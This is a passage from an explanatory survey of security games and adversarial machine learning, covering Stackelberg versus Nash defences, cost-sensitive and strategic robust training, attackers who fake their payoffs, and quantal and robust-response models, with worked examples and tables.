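
| Game | Stackelberg cover | Nash cover | Worst-case plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 (5) | 0, 1/2, 1/2 (12.5) | 0, 1/2, 1/2 (12.5) |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 (2) | 1, 0, 0 (10) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 (10.5) |
| 3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 (6.5) | 0, 3/4, 1/4 (14.1) | 0, 3/10, 7/10 (14.1) |

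The worst-case plan matches the Nash cover in Game 1, the Stackelberg cover in Game 2 and neither in Game 3. A worst-case planner assumes that the attacker will hit the sensitive target however well the guard protects it. The planner therefore ignores deterrence, and chooses the deterrent cover in Game 2 only by coincidence.

In Game 1, relying on deterrence adds little to the defender's loss if deterrence fails. If the defender uses the Stackelberg cover but the attacker isn't watching and plays its Nash strategy, the defender loses 12.83 instead of 12.5. If the attacker is watching, the defender loses 5 instead of 12.5.

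### How often the plans disagree

To find out whether such cases are common, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each combination of number of guards, number of attacks, schedule size and number of schedules. Payoffs were whole numbers from −10 to 10, and covering an attacked target always raised the defender's payoff and lowered the attacker's.

For each game they computed a Stackelberg plan x̂ and then used a linear program to test whether it belongs to any Nash equilibrium. The program looks for attack probabilities q(y) and a number Z such that

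$$\sum_y q(y)=1,\qquad q(y)=0\ \text{ if } y\notin\mathrm{BR}(\hat x),$$

$$\sum_y q(y)L(d,y)\ \ge\ Z\ \text{ for all } d,\quad\text{with equality if } \hat x(d)>0.$$

The first line restricts the attacker to best responses. The second requires every pure defence used in the plan to be a best response to q. If the program has a solution, x̂ and q form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, no Nash equilibrium includes x̂.

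With one attack and single-target schedules, the plan always passed, as the theorem guarantees. With one attack and rigid schedules of two or three targets, it failed in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of schedules grew. Korzhyk and colleagues find this encouraging for air marshals, because most of their tours have two flights and there are many tours relative to the number of targets. With two or three attacks, the plan failed much more often across a wide range of other settings.

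These percentages measure how often the plans differ in games with random payoffs, not how much a defender loses by choosing the wrong one. The plans must agree when the attacker can hit every target, because the attacker then has only one option and the defender cannot deter anything. In Game 1 with three attacks, the defender guards only targets 2 and 3, whether or not the attacker is watching, and loses 14.

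### When the defender doesn't know whether the attacker is watching

Korzhyk and colleagues model a defender who must commit without knowing whether the attacker will observe the defender's probabilities. The attacker observes them with probability p and otherwise acts without seeing them. The game is Stackelberg when p = 1 and simultaneous when p = 0. If a Stackelberg plan is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium choice for every p, since no other defence does better against either kind of attacker.

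In the game with rigid schedules, the choice between s = 1 and s = 1/2 depends on p, the probability that the attacker is watching. Committing to s = 1/2 instead of s = 1 gains the defender 11.5 if the attacker is watching. If the attacker isn't watching, the defender loses 0.5, because the guard is away from the attacked target more often. The defender should therefore commit to s = 1/2 if 11.5p > 0.5(1 − p), or p > 1/24 (about 4.2%).

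Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) found in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* that the equilibrium can require an unusual kind of randomization. Each cell in their example gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| Down | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

The attacker chooses Far left if the defender plays Up with probability 8/9 or more, and Far right if the defender plays Up with probability 1/9 or less. If the attacker always observes the defender's strategy, the defender commits to playing Up with probability 8/9 or 1/9 and gets a payoff of 9.11. In the only Nash equilibrium, the defender gets 0.5.

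Now let p = 0.99. If the defender always committed to 8/9, an attacker who wasn't watching would expect this and play Far left. The defender could then switch to 1/9, which is just as good when the attacker is watching and gives the defender 9.89 instead of 9.11 when the attacker isn't. The same argument rules out always committing to 1/9. In equilibrium, the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between committing to 8/9 and 1/9. This is different from playing Up half the time, because a watching attacker sees which probability the defender chose and reacts to it. The defender's expected payoff is about 9.03.

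Standard algorithms can't solve this game directly because the defender can commit to infinitely many probability distributions. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr start with a short list of commitments and find a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to that list. They then compute the defender's best commitment against the attacker's equilibrium strategy, using one linear program per attack, as Conitzer and Sandholm do. If the new commitment does better, they add it to the list and repeat. The procedure must stop, because every new commitment is a corner of one of finitely many regions. The defender never needs to randomize over more commitments than it has pure defences.

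In tests on games with 15 actions per player, the procedure needed only a few rounds, and the defender rarely had to randomize over commitments. In many games of standard types, the defender's equilibrium strategy was both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy. This was much less common in games with uniformly random payoffs, so the value of p mattered more there. The defender must estimate p, and the model is more likely to have several equilibria when p is small.

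Other work relaxes observation in different ways:

- *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies a defender only some of whose actions are observable, and defines solutions that include Nash and Stackelberg equilibria as special cases.
- *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) has the follower infer the leader's strategy from repeated observations, and bounds the leader's payoff in terms of how random its strategy is.
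- *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* allows errors both in what the attacker sees and in how the defender carries out its plan. Earlier Stackelberg strategies perform poorly under these errors, and the paper offers an algorithm for more robust ones.

### Many cheap attacks

Attackers with drones or software can often launch many attacks at once. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that many later works rely on the agreement theorem when they assume that commitment stays optimal under uncertain observation. The theorem supports this assumption only when the attacker makes a single attack and the defender's schedules are divisible.

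*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets no limit on the number of attacks. The defender places sensors on the links of a network, and the attacker sends an intruder to every target where it expects to gain. Because the attacker does not have to choose between targets, a visible defence can deter an attack only by making that target unprofitable.

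The minimax result extends to several simultaneous attacks if the payoffs have a common ratio, meaning that at every target, detecting an intruder raises the defender's payoff by c times as much as it lowers the attacker's. The defender's payoff is then −c times the attacker's, plus an amount that depends only on which targets the attacker chooses. By the rule for attacker costs, the Nash defences are therefore exactly those that minimize the attacker's largest payoff, however many attacks there are. In Game 1 the ratio is 1/2 at target 1 and 3/2 at the others, so the rule does not apply. Lin and colleagues also identify a weighted zero-sum case in which the Nash and Stackelberg payoffs coincide.

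An attacker who sees where the sensors are can find the best routes with a shortest-path calculation. If the attacker knows only the probabilities of different sensor layouts, finding the best response is NP-hard, which makes it harder to justify the usual assumption that the attacker best-responds.

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) models a game in which each attacking drone can strike several times and the defender can move its own drones after seeing a strike. The algorithm divides the city into neighbourhoods, solves a game between one attacking and one defending drone in each, and then allocates the defending drones among the neighbourhoods. The result is approximately a Stackelberg equilibrium under certain conditions on the city's layout. In tests on maps of 80 cities, the algorithm did better than simpler rules based on earlier work.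 Small changes in the assumed rewards and penalties changed the defender's payoff roughly in proportion.

### Three players

*Coincidence analysis of Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in three-player leader-follower security games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the two equilibria to coincide when three players move in turn. In one of its games, a defender chooses how often to secure a system, then an insider chooses how much information to sell, and then an attacker chooses how often to attack. Each player picks a number from an interval. The result requires every best response to be unique and change smoothly, so it does not cover games like the guard's.

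For the defender and the insider, the condition compares two slopes of the player's payoff as it raises its own number:

- the *Stackelberg slope*, which includes the reactions of the players who move later;
- the *Nash slope*, which holds the other players' choices fixed.

Every Stackelberg equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if and only if two conditions hold. Close to the equilibrium, the insider's two slopes must never have opposite signs. The defender's two slopes must either have the same sign there, or its Nash slope must be zero at the equilibrium. If both of a player's slopes are positive, for example, the player chooses the top of its interval whether or not the others observe its choice. The attacker needs no such condition because it moves last, so its choice is a best response in both games. Xu and colleagues also give a condition for at least one Stackelberg equilibrium to be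 a Nash equilibrium, and they bound the distance between the two sets of equilibria.

Let x be the defence rate, y the information sold and z the attack rate. The defender's payoff is x/(2z) − C_D x, and the attacker's best rate is √(x/(2C_A))/(1 − y), where C_D and C_A are the costs of defending and attacking. The slopes for the defender are

$$\text{Nash: }(1-y)\sqrt{\frac{C_A}{2x}}-C_D,\qquad \text{Stackelberg: }\frac{1-y}{2}\sqrt{\frac{C_A}{2x}}-C_D.$$

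A defender whose rate the attacker observes gains only half as much from extra defence as one whose rate is hidden, because the attacker responds by attacking more often. The equilibria agree if C_A/C_D² is at least 8x_max/(1 − y_max)², where the defender chooses its highest rate in both games, or at most 2x_min/(1 − y_min)², where it chooses its lowest. Between these limits they can differ. If both defence rates lie strictly inside the interval and the insider sells the same amount in both games, the Nash defence rate is four times the Stackelberg rate. The Nash defender's payoff is then zero, because its defence costs as much as it gains.

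Visibility can also make defence more valuable. In Varshney and Wu (2026), *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture*, the attacker picks one route through a network and decides how much effort to spend on it. If each unit of effort yields Θ and the cost of effort is c_A a²/2, the best effort is a = Θ/c_A and the damage is Θ²/c_A. When the attacker sees the defence, a slight reduction in Θ lowers the damage by 2Θ/c_A per unit of reduction, because the attacker also cuts its effort. If the attacker chose its effort without seeing the defence, the damage would fall by only Θ/c_A per unit. The defender should therefore harden this network more when the attacker can see the defence, whereas in the insider game it should defend less.

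## The cost of training for the worst case against attackers with narrower goals

A guard who knows what the attacker wants can leave some sites less protected, and someone training a classifier can likewise protect less against errors that don't help the attacker. A spammer gains when a filter accepts spam but not when it blocks a legitimate message. Adversarial training protects against both errors equally.

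Suppose that 40% of messages are spam and 60% are legitimate. The filter easily tells them apart as originally worded, but an attacker can reword any message into the same ambiguous form, which the filter must either accept or block. If it accepts the form, an attacker can get all the spam through. If it blocks the form, an attacker who wants errors of any kind can get all the legitimate messages blocked by rewording them. The table gives the share of errors.

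| Ambiguous messages | Attacker wants any error | Attacker wants spam accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 40% | 40% |
| Block | 60% | 0% |

The worst-case plan is to accept. It protects the legitimate messages, which the spammer never meant to touch, and gives the spammer everything it wants. The Stackelberg plan against the spammer is to block. Blocking has the lower average loss unless the defender puts the chance of facing the broader attacker above two thirds.

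### Stackelberg prediction games

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering as a game between an email provider, which commits to a filter, and a sender, which sees the filter and then rewrites its messages. Each side has its own objective. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) summarizes the resulting bilevel problem, in which the provider minimizes its prediction loss on data the sender has already altered in its own interest.

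Later work has concentrated on a version in which both sides measure success by squared error, because it is easier to solve. Suppose that the filter gives a message u the score w·u, where 1 means spam and 0 means legitimate. The spammer picks the altered message u′ that minimizes

$$(w\cdot u')^2+\gamma\,\|u'-u\|^2,$$

where γ sets how much it dislikes changing its message. Setting the derivative to zero gives the score after the attack:

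$$w\cdot u'=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\|w\|^2}\;w\cdot u.$$

If ‖w‖² equals γ, the spammer halves the score. A filter that spreads its weight over four equally informative features instead of one can give the original message the same score with ‖w‖² a quarter as large, and the spammer then lowers the score by only a fifth. The spammer may make any change, subject to a penalty, and the filter determines which change is best for the spammer after the penalty, so the model has no fixed attack set.

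*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that this assumes the attacker knows the filter completely and the defender knows the attacker's costs and options perfectly. In practice, email providers do not publish their filters. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies the case in which both sides move at the same time and their costs need not be opposed, and gives conditions for a unique Nash equilibrium. Computation also remains a limit. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) still works on the squared-error case, and says that existing methods are of limited use when messages have many features.

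### Counting only the errors that do harm

A trainer who doesn't know the attacker's goal may still know which errors do harm. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, represent these harms with a *cost matrix* C, whose entry C_cj is the harm done when an attacker gets an input with the correct label c classified as j. They argue that training against every error uses much of a network's capacity to defend against changes that nobody would want to make.

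Their method builds on *certified* training, which produces a proof that no permitted change can fool the network on a given input. For each wrong label j, it computes a lower bound J_cj on the gap between the score of the correct label and the score of j, valid for every change in the attack set. If the bound is positive, no permitted change can make the network answer j. Zhang and Evans then add to the ordinary training loss a penalty for each input,

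$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j}C_{cj}\,e^{-J_{cj}}\Bigr).$$

A label with zero cost drops out of the sum, so the trainer stops paying to keep it away.

The experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The baseline was the same kind of network trained against every error. The table shows the share of relevant images for which the network is not proven safe against the errors that count.

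| Data | Errors that count | Trained against all errors (%) | Trained against the listed errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 read as 9 | 10.08 | 1.02 |
| MNIST | 8 read as any other digit | 22.28 | 5.75 |
| MNIST | Any even digit misread | 13.13 | 9.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Frog classified as bird | 19.90 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dog classified as anything else | 57.20 | 28.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animal classified as vehicle | 16.67 | 7.42 |

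The gain tends to be larger when fewer types of error count. On CIFAR-10, the cost-sensitive networks also misclassified fewer unaltered pictures than the baseline, between 24.8% and 31.6% compared with 31.8%. The networks were small, though, and on CIFAR-10 the attacker could change each pixel value by only 2/255 of its range, a quarter of the budget in Robey and colleagues' experiments.

Costs can also differ in size. For an attacker who forges cheques by raising digits, Zhang and Evans set the cost of reading i as a larger digit j at (j − i)², so reading a 1 as a 9 has a cost of 64 and reading a 3 as a 4 has a cost of 1. Cost-sensitive training reduced the average cost from 2.245 to 0.947. This measure overstates what the defender can lose, because it adds up the costs of all the labels that the network cannot rule out, although a forger can only write one of them. For example, if a 1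 might become a 7 or a 9, the total is 36 + 64 = 100.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks by using randomized smoothing. If the smoothed classifier's answer is right and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change of Euclidean size below

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr]$$

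can alter it, where p_A is the probability of the right answer on a noisy copy, p_B that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Xin and colleagues let p_B be the probability of the most likely *harmful* answer instead. For example, take σ = 0.5 and suppose that the right answer has probability 0.6, a harmless wrong answer 0.3 and the likeliest harmful answer 0.05. The guarantee against any error reaches a distance of 0.19, and the guarantee against harmful errors reaches 0.47. The classifier is the same in both cases.

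Taking into account during training which errors matter improves the guarantees further. When one particular CIFAR-10 error counted, the best of four standard methods had a guarantee against it for 58.0% of the relevant pictures, and Xin and colleagues' method had one for 92.4%, with about the same overall accuracy. When every error on one class counted, the figures were 27.3% and 54.8%. However, one of the standard methods reached 53.5% in that second test after Xin and colleagues gave the sensitive pictures more weight in training, so most of the improvement there came from knowing which errors matter rather than from the new training method. In a direct comparison on a single error, Zhang and Evans's method had a guarantee for 92.4% of the relevant pictures and Xin and colleagues' method for 93.5%, but their overall accuracies were 61.2% and 80.9%.

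A cost of zero can mean that the defender does not mind an error, or that the defender expects no attacker to cause it. Xin and colleagues do not separate these meanings when they read a zero cost as a sign that attackers have no significant incentive to cause the error. If the defender does not mind the error, leaving it out is safe whatever the attacker wants. The defender is still minimizing its largest loss over a fixed attack set, only with a different loss function. If the defender does mind but thinks no attacker would bother, leaving the error out is a bet on the attacker's motives. In Xin and colleagues' medical example, the costs reflect harm alone. They set the cost of calling a malignant skin lesion benign at ten times the cost of the opposite error. Their classifier found 41.3% of the malignant lesions, compared with at most 25% for the other smoothing methods, and that gain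 does not depend on anyone trying to deceive the classifier.

### A payoff matrix for the attacker

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, make the bet on motives explicit. The defender still wants to avoid every error, but the attacker has payoffs of its own, in a matrix G whose entry G_cj is what it gains when an input with correct label c receives the label j. The attacker gains nothing from a correct label, so G_cc = 0. Write h(u) for the label that the classifier gives to input u. The attacker moves u within the permitted set B(u) to

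$$u'_G\in\arg\max_{u'\in B(u)}\ G_{c,h(u')}.$$

For example, a spammer's matrix has a 1 where spam is labelled legitimate and zeros elsewhere. An attacker who wants to pass everything off as a bird has a column of ones under "bird", except in the row for actual birds. Adversarial training assumes an attacker whose matrix has ones everywhere off the diagonal.

The defender rarely knows G exactly, so Ehrenberg and colleagues let it choose a set 𝒢 of plausible matrices and plan for the worst of them. In the notation used here, the problem can be written as

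$$\min_h\ \mathbb E_{(u,c)}\Bigl[\max_{G\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbf 1\{h(u'_G)\ne c\}\Bigr],$$

where the bracket is 1 if some attacker in the set causes an error on the input and 0 otherwise. This is a worst-case problem over goals wrapped around a Stackelberg prediction of the reply to each goal.

If 𝒢 contains every matrix with a zero diagonal, the problem becomes ordinary adversarial training. The proof has two steps:

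1. Every reply u′_G is a permitted change to u, so no attacker in the set can do more damage than the most harmful permitted change.
2. The set contains the matrix with ones everywhere off the diagonal. If any permitted change causes an error, an attacker with this matrix makes such a change.

The two losses are therefore equal for every classifier. Removing matrices from 𝒢 can only lower the loss the defender plans for, so a smaller set can allow higher accuracy but protects less if it omits the real attacker.

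If payoffs are never negative and an attacker who cannot gain leaves the input alone, the error depends only on which entries of G are positive, not on their size. The correct label gives the attacker a payoff of zero, so whenever it can reach a label with a positive payoff, its best reply is a wrong label. A defender who is sure that the attacker wants dog pictures labelled as vehicles therefore need not know whether it prefers trucks to ships. The attacker's ranking of labels would matter if the defender counted some errors as worse than others.

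Ehrenberg and colleagues' method, *strategic training*, runs the usual loop of attacking the current network and updating it on the result, but the simulated attacker pursues payoffs from the set. For a payoff matrix that rewards only label j, the search has to raise the margin

$$f_j(u')-\max_{k\ne j}f_k(u'),$$

the amount by which j's score beats all the others. A trainer can run this search for each label that some attacker in the set might want, as the BETA algorithm does for every wrong label, and train on the most successful result. The permitted set B(u) stays fixed throughout, but the part of it that the attacker uses changes as the network's answers change.

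### How much the narrower goals are worth

*Adversaries With Incentives* tests a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. After normal training, the network classified 93.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. After adversarial training, it classified 79.8% of them correctly, and 45.5% under attack by a worst-case attacker. Against attackers who each want one particular label, the adversarially trained network averaged 69.9% accuracy. The worst-case figure therefore understates its accuracy against these narrower attackers by an average of 24 points, but the 13-point loss on unaltered pictures is the same whichever attacker it faces.

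Giving up those 13 points may not be worthwhile if attacks are rare. If an attack always fools the normally trained network, adversarial training raises average accuracy only when the attacker alters more than about 23% of the pictures. At that rate, the 13.3 points lost on unaltered pictures roughly balance the 45.5 points gained on altered ones (13.3 × 0.77 ≈ 45.5 × 0.23). Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) similarly argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many threats do not justify using robust models, because attacks are unlikely or better remedies exist outside machine learning. They also identify cases where robust models are necessary.

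Ehrenberg and colleagues then trained a network against attackers who want it to give an image the wrong kind of label, such as a vehicle label for an animal.

| Attacker | Accuracy after adversarial training (%) | Accuracy after strategic training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a label of a different kind | 67.4 | 73.4 |
| Wants any error | 45.5 | 33.4 |

Compared with worst-case training, strategic training gains 6.0 points if the defender is right about the attacker and loses 12.1 if the attacker is worst-case. A defender choosing between these two networks does better on average with strategic training only if it thinks the chance of a worst-case attacker is below about one in three. The guard who committed to x = 3/8 also relied on being right about the attacker.

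The gain also depends on which errors the attacker wants. In Zhang and Evans's test on digits, a network was trained against all errors, and the share of images without a proof of safety was 0.26% for ones being read as nines and 10% for nines being read as fours. Digits that look alike are harder to tell apart. An attacker who wants a label of the same kind, such as "dog" for a cat, wants errors that a worst-case attacker would mostly choose anyway, so knowing its goal should help the trainer less. Ehrenberg and colleagues conclude more generally that the gains depend on how the attacker's incentives relate to the structure of the task.

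### When the defender guesses wrong

The simplest objection is that the defender is guessing. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows how badly a guess can fail. It studies people who will alter their data to get a favourable decision, such as a loan, only if the benefit exceeds the cost. The defender knows what these people want but not exactly what a change costs them. It must choose one classifier and cannot learn from experience.

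According to one theorem, for any two different cost matrices, which specify how hard each feature is to change relative to the others, there is a population on which each matrix has a perfect classifier. But every classifier that is perfect under the assumed matrix can be wrong on as much as half of that population under the true matrix.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Half the applicants are unqualified and score 0, and the other half are qualified and score 0.05. Everyone can raise their score by up to r. If r = 0.8, an acceptance threshold of 0.82 is perfect, because the qualified can reach 0.85 and the unqualified only 0.8. But if r is really 0.9, the unqualified can also reach 0.82, and the classifier misclassifies half the applicants. A threshold of 0.92 would be perfect for r = 0.9, but it rejects everyone if r = 0.8.

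Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's theorem rules out a guarantee that a rough guess of the cost works on all data. It does not imply that such a guess fails on ordinary data, because they choose the population to make it fail. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) restates the result: a defender who commits to a single assumed cost has no such guarantee unless the assumption is exactly right.

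Their remedy, which Ehrenberg and colleagues also use for payoffs, is for the defender to plan for the worst case over a set of plausible costs. They show that for a linear classifier with weights β, a person can raise their score by at most u\*‖β‖\*, where u\* is the largest change worth making and ‖β‖\* measures how sensitive the score is to the lowest-cost changes. The training loss adds this amount to everyone's score. If the true cost lies in the set, the bound on the error holds, even if the cost varies within the set over time. A wider set is more likely to contain the true cost but slows the convergence of training. Planning for the worst case also doesn't help in the example with the two thresholds, because any threshold that is perfect for one value of r errs on half of the applicants for the other, and no threshold has a worst-case error below half.

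A defender with weak evidence about the attacker has reason to make 𝒢 large because, as with any attack set, including an unnecessary goal lowers accuracy somewhat, while leaving out a goal the attacker has removes the guarantee.

### When goals change

The defence can also change attackers' incentives. If the spam filter blocks all ambiguous messages, someone may find it worthwhile to make a competitor's newsletter look ambiguous so that it gets blocked. The filter made no errors against the spammer, but it would then err on up to 60% of messages.

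*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies a related case, in which a classifier's past decisions change how much manipulation costs people later. The planner optimizes over two stages, and the set of possible costs in the second stage depends on the classifier used in the first, as the attack set depended on the defender's decision in Goktas and Greenwald's example. In experiments that combined real university admissions data with simulated behaviour, this approach was slightly less accurate in the first stage but had a much lower overall loss and led to less manipulation.

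### When the attacker hides its goals

A defender who faces repeated attacks could learn the attacker's payoffs by watching how it responds to different defences. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker who anticipates this can act as if it had different payoffs. In a security game where guards can cover any target, leading the defender to a worst-case plan is always optimal for the attacker. The attacker can do this by pretending that the game is zero-sum if the worst-case plan covers every target some of the time and none all of the time.

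For example, an attack on A in the guard's game costs the attacker 4. A guard who knows this commits to x = 3/8, and the attacker hits B and gains 2.25. Suppose the attacker behaves as if attacking A cost it nothing. The guard then concludes that the game is zero-sum and commits to x = 5/8. An attacker without that cost would be indifferent between the sites, so the real one can attack B every time without revealing its cost. The attacker's gain and the guard's loss both rise from 2.25 to 3.75.

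The disguise cancels the benefit of learning, but the defender still ends up with the worst-case plan and its guarantee, so it is no worse off than if it had never tried to learn. This result applies to security games, and *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) notes that it does not hold for two-player games in general. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show that, for several forms of learning, the attacker can always compute optimal or near-optimal fake payoffs.

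Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a *policy*, a rule that specifies a defence for every set of payoffs it might learn, and choose that policy to account for deception. For example, if the defender learns zero-sum payoffs, it could play x = 0.62 instead of 0.625. An attacker without costs would then strictly prefer A, so the real attacker would have to go there to keep up the pretence, and it would lose 0.2. This raises the defender's loss against a genuine zero-sum attacker only from 3.75 to 3.8. But the attacker could claim a cost of 0.1 instead and gain 3.71, so the policy has to account for every claim the attacker could make. Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the best policy and a simpler method for cases in which the possible payoffs are unknown. In randomly generated games, both improved the defender's payoff significantly compared with ignoring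 the deception.

The model assumes that the attacker keeps up its disguise, since a change in behaviour would alert the defender. But an attacker who needs only one success has no reason to maintain it. It could request only labels of a different kind until the defender had trained for them, then switch to causing any error it could. On CIFAR-10, it would then face a network with 33.4% accuracy instead of 45.5% until the defender noticed and retrained.

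## Attackers who respond imperfectly

Against an attacker who loses 4 by attacking A, the guard's best commitment is x = 3/8. The defender then loses 2.25 if the attacker chooses B, as expected, but 6.25 if the attacker slightly misjudges and chooses A.

Real attackers can make mistakes for many reasons. They may have watched the guard for only a few nights, or the best reply may be hard to compute, as in Lin and colleagues' sensor networks.

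In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistakes only help the defender, but in a general-sum game, a mistake can hurt the defender more than the attacker's best response would. The defender can estimate how likely each mistake is, or set a limit on the size of the mistakes it plans for and prepare for the worst one within that limit.

### Giving each mistake a probability

In the *quantal response* model, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, the attacker sometimes chooses every attack but chooses better ones more often. The usual formula for the probability of attack y is

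$$q_y(x)=\frac{e^{\lambda V(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\lambda V(x,y')}}.$$

λ measures the attacker's precision. If λ = 0, the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing a best response. The defender has to estimate λ from past choices, and its value depends on the defender's units for payoffs.

An attack on B is worth 16x − 6 more to the guard's attacker than an attack on A. The attacker therefore goes to A with probability 1/(1 + e^{λ(16x−6)}), and the defender's expected loss is

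$$6x+\frac{10-16x}{1+e^{\lambda(16x-6)}}.$$

With λ = 1, the defender's average loss is smallest at x ≈ 0.49, where it is 3.24 and the attacker goes to A 13% of the time. The table gives the best x for other values of λ, and the loss if the attacker always chooses the more harmful site.

| λ | Best x | Share of attacks on A | Expected loss | Loss from the more harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
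| 0 | 1 | 50% | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.563 | 32% | 3.70 | 4.37 |
| 1 | 0.493 | 13% | 3.24 | 5.07 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 2% | 2.61 | 5.78 |
| Perfect attacker | 0.375 | 0% | 2.25 | 6.25 |

With the worst-case plan, x = 5/8, the defender loses 3.75 against each of these attackers, so knowing λ reduces that loss by 0.05 if λ = 0.25 and by 1.14 if λ = 5.

Under the exact Stackelberg plan, x = 3/8, both sites are worth the same to the attacker, so it attacks each half the time for every finite λ, and the defender loses 4.25. The worst-case plan does better against any attacker of this kind, however precise. But if λ is large, an x slightly above 3/8 is better than both.

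The defender gains much less from modelling the attacker's mistakes when the attacker's costs are zero and the game is zero-sum. With λ = 1, the best x moves from 0.625 to about 0.64, and the expected loss falls from 3.75 to 3.73.

A variant called *subjective utility quantal response* replaces the attacker's expected payoff in the exponent with a weighted sum,

$$w_1x_i+w_2R_i+w_3P_i,$$

where xᵢ is the cover at target i, Rᵢ is what the attacker gets there if it succeeds and Pᵢ is what it gets if a guard catches it. Researchers estimate the three weights from people's choices. In an expected payoff, an extra hour of cover deters the attacker more at targets with higher stakes. In the weighted sum, it lowers a target's score by the same amount everywhere. This may describe people who look at the guards, the prize and the penalty separately without multiplying probabilities by payoffs.

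### Limiting the size of the mistake

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, do without probabilities. They let the attacker choose any attack that is worth less than δ below its best one:

$$\mathrm{BR}_\delta(x)=\bigl\{y\in Y:\ V(x,y)>\max_{y'}V(x,y')-\delta\bigr\}.$$

In a *robust Stackelberg equilibrium*, the defender solves

$$\min_{x\in X}\ \max_{y\in\mathrm{BR}_\delta(x)}L(x,y).$$

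The reason for the mistake does not matter. For example, if the defender's estimate of each of the attacker's payoffs is wrong by at most ε, a perfect attacker may seem to make mistakes of up to 2ε. The defender can allow for this by adding 2ε to δ.

The definition excludes attacks that are exactly δ below the best. Gan and colleagues show that if it included them, some games would have no best defence, because the defender could approach the lowest loss but never reach it.

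In the guard's game, the attacker goes to B for certain if B is better for it by at least δ. This requires 16x − 6 ≥ δ, so the guard does best to choose x = (6 + δ)/16 and loses

$$2.25+0.375\,\delta.$$

At δ = 4, this gives x = 5/8, the worst-case plan, with a loss of 3.75. For larger δ, the loss stays at 3.75.

If δ = 1, the robust plan is x = 7/16, with a loss of 2.625. Against the same attacker, the loss can be 6.25 under the Stackelberg plan and is 3.75 under the worst-case plan.

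### From the Stackelberg loss to the worst-case loss

Let R(δ) be the defender's loss in the robust equilibrium. Gan and colleagues prove that in every finite game, if 0 < δ ≤ δ′,

$$S^*\ \le\ R(\delta)\ \le\ R(\delta')\ \le\ W^*.$$

BR_δ(x) contains all the best responses and grows with δ, so the defender's maximum loss over it is at least the maximum over the best responses and cannot fall as δ increases. Once δ exceeds the largest difference between the attacker's payoffs, BR_δ(x) is the whole attack set Y at every x, and the defender faces the ordinary worst-case problem. A worst-case plan over a fixed attack set is therefore a robust Stackelberg plan against an attacker who could make any mistake.

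The same structure appears in optimization research that involves no attacker. *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019) protects a leader against a follower who stops a little short of its optimum, and describes the result as robust optimization with an uncertainty set that depends on the decision. In the paper's example, the leader wants the smallest nonnegative x and needs the follower's y to be at least 1 − x/10. The follower wants the largest possible y, up to 1 + x/10. With a perfect follower, x = 0 is enough. If the follower may stop 0.1 short, the leader needs 0.9 + x/10 ≥ 1 − x/10, so the smallest x is 0.5.

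How fast the loss rises with δ depends on how strongly the defender can influence the attacker's choice. Gan and colleagues define the *inducibility gap* Δ as the largest number such that, for every attack, some defence makes that attack better for the attacker than all others by at least Δ. The guard can make A better than B for the attacker by up to 6 (at x = 0) and B better than A by up to 10 (at x = 1), so Δ = 6.

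If the defender's losses lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, then

$$R(\delta)\ \le\ S^*+\frac{\delta}{\Delta}.$$

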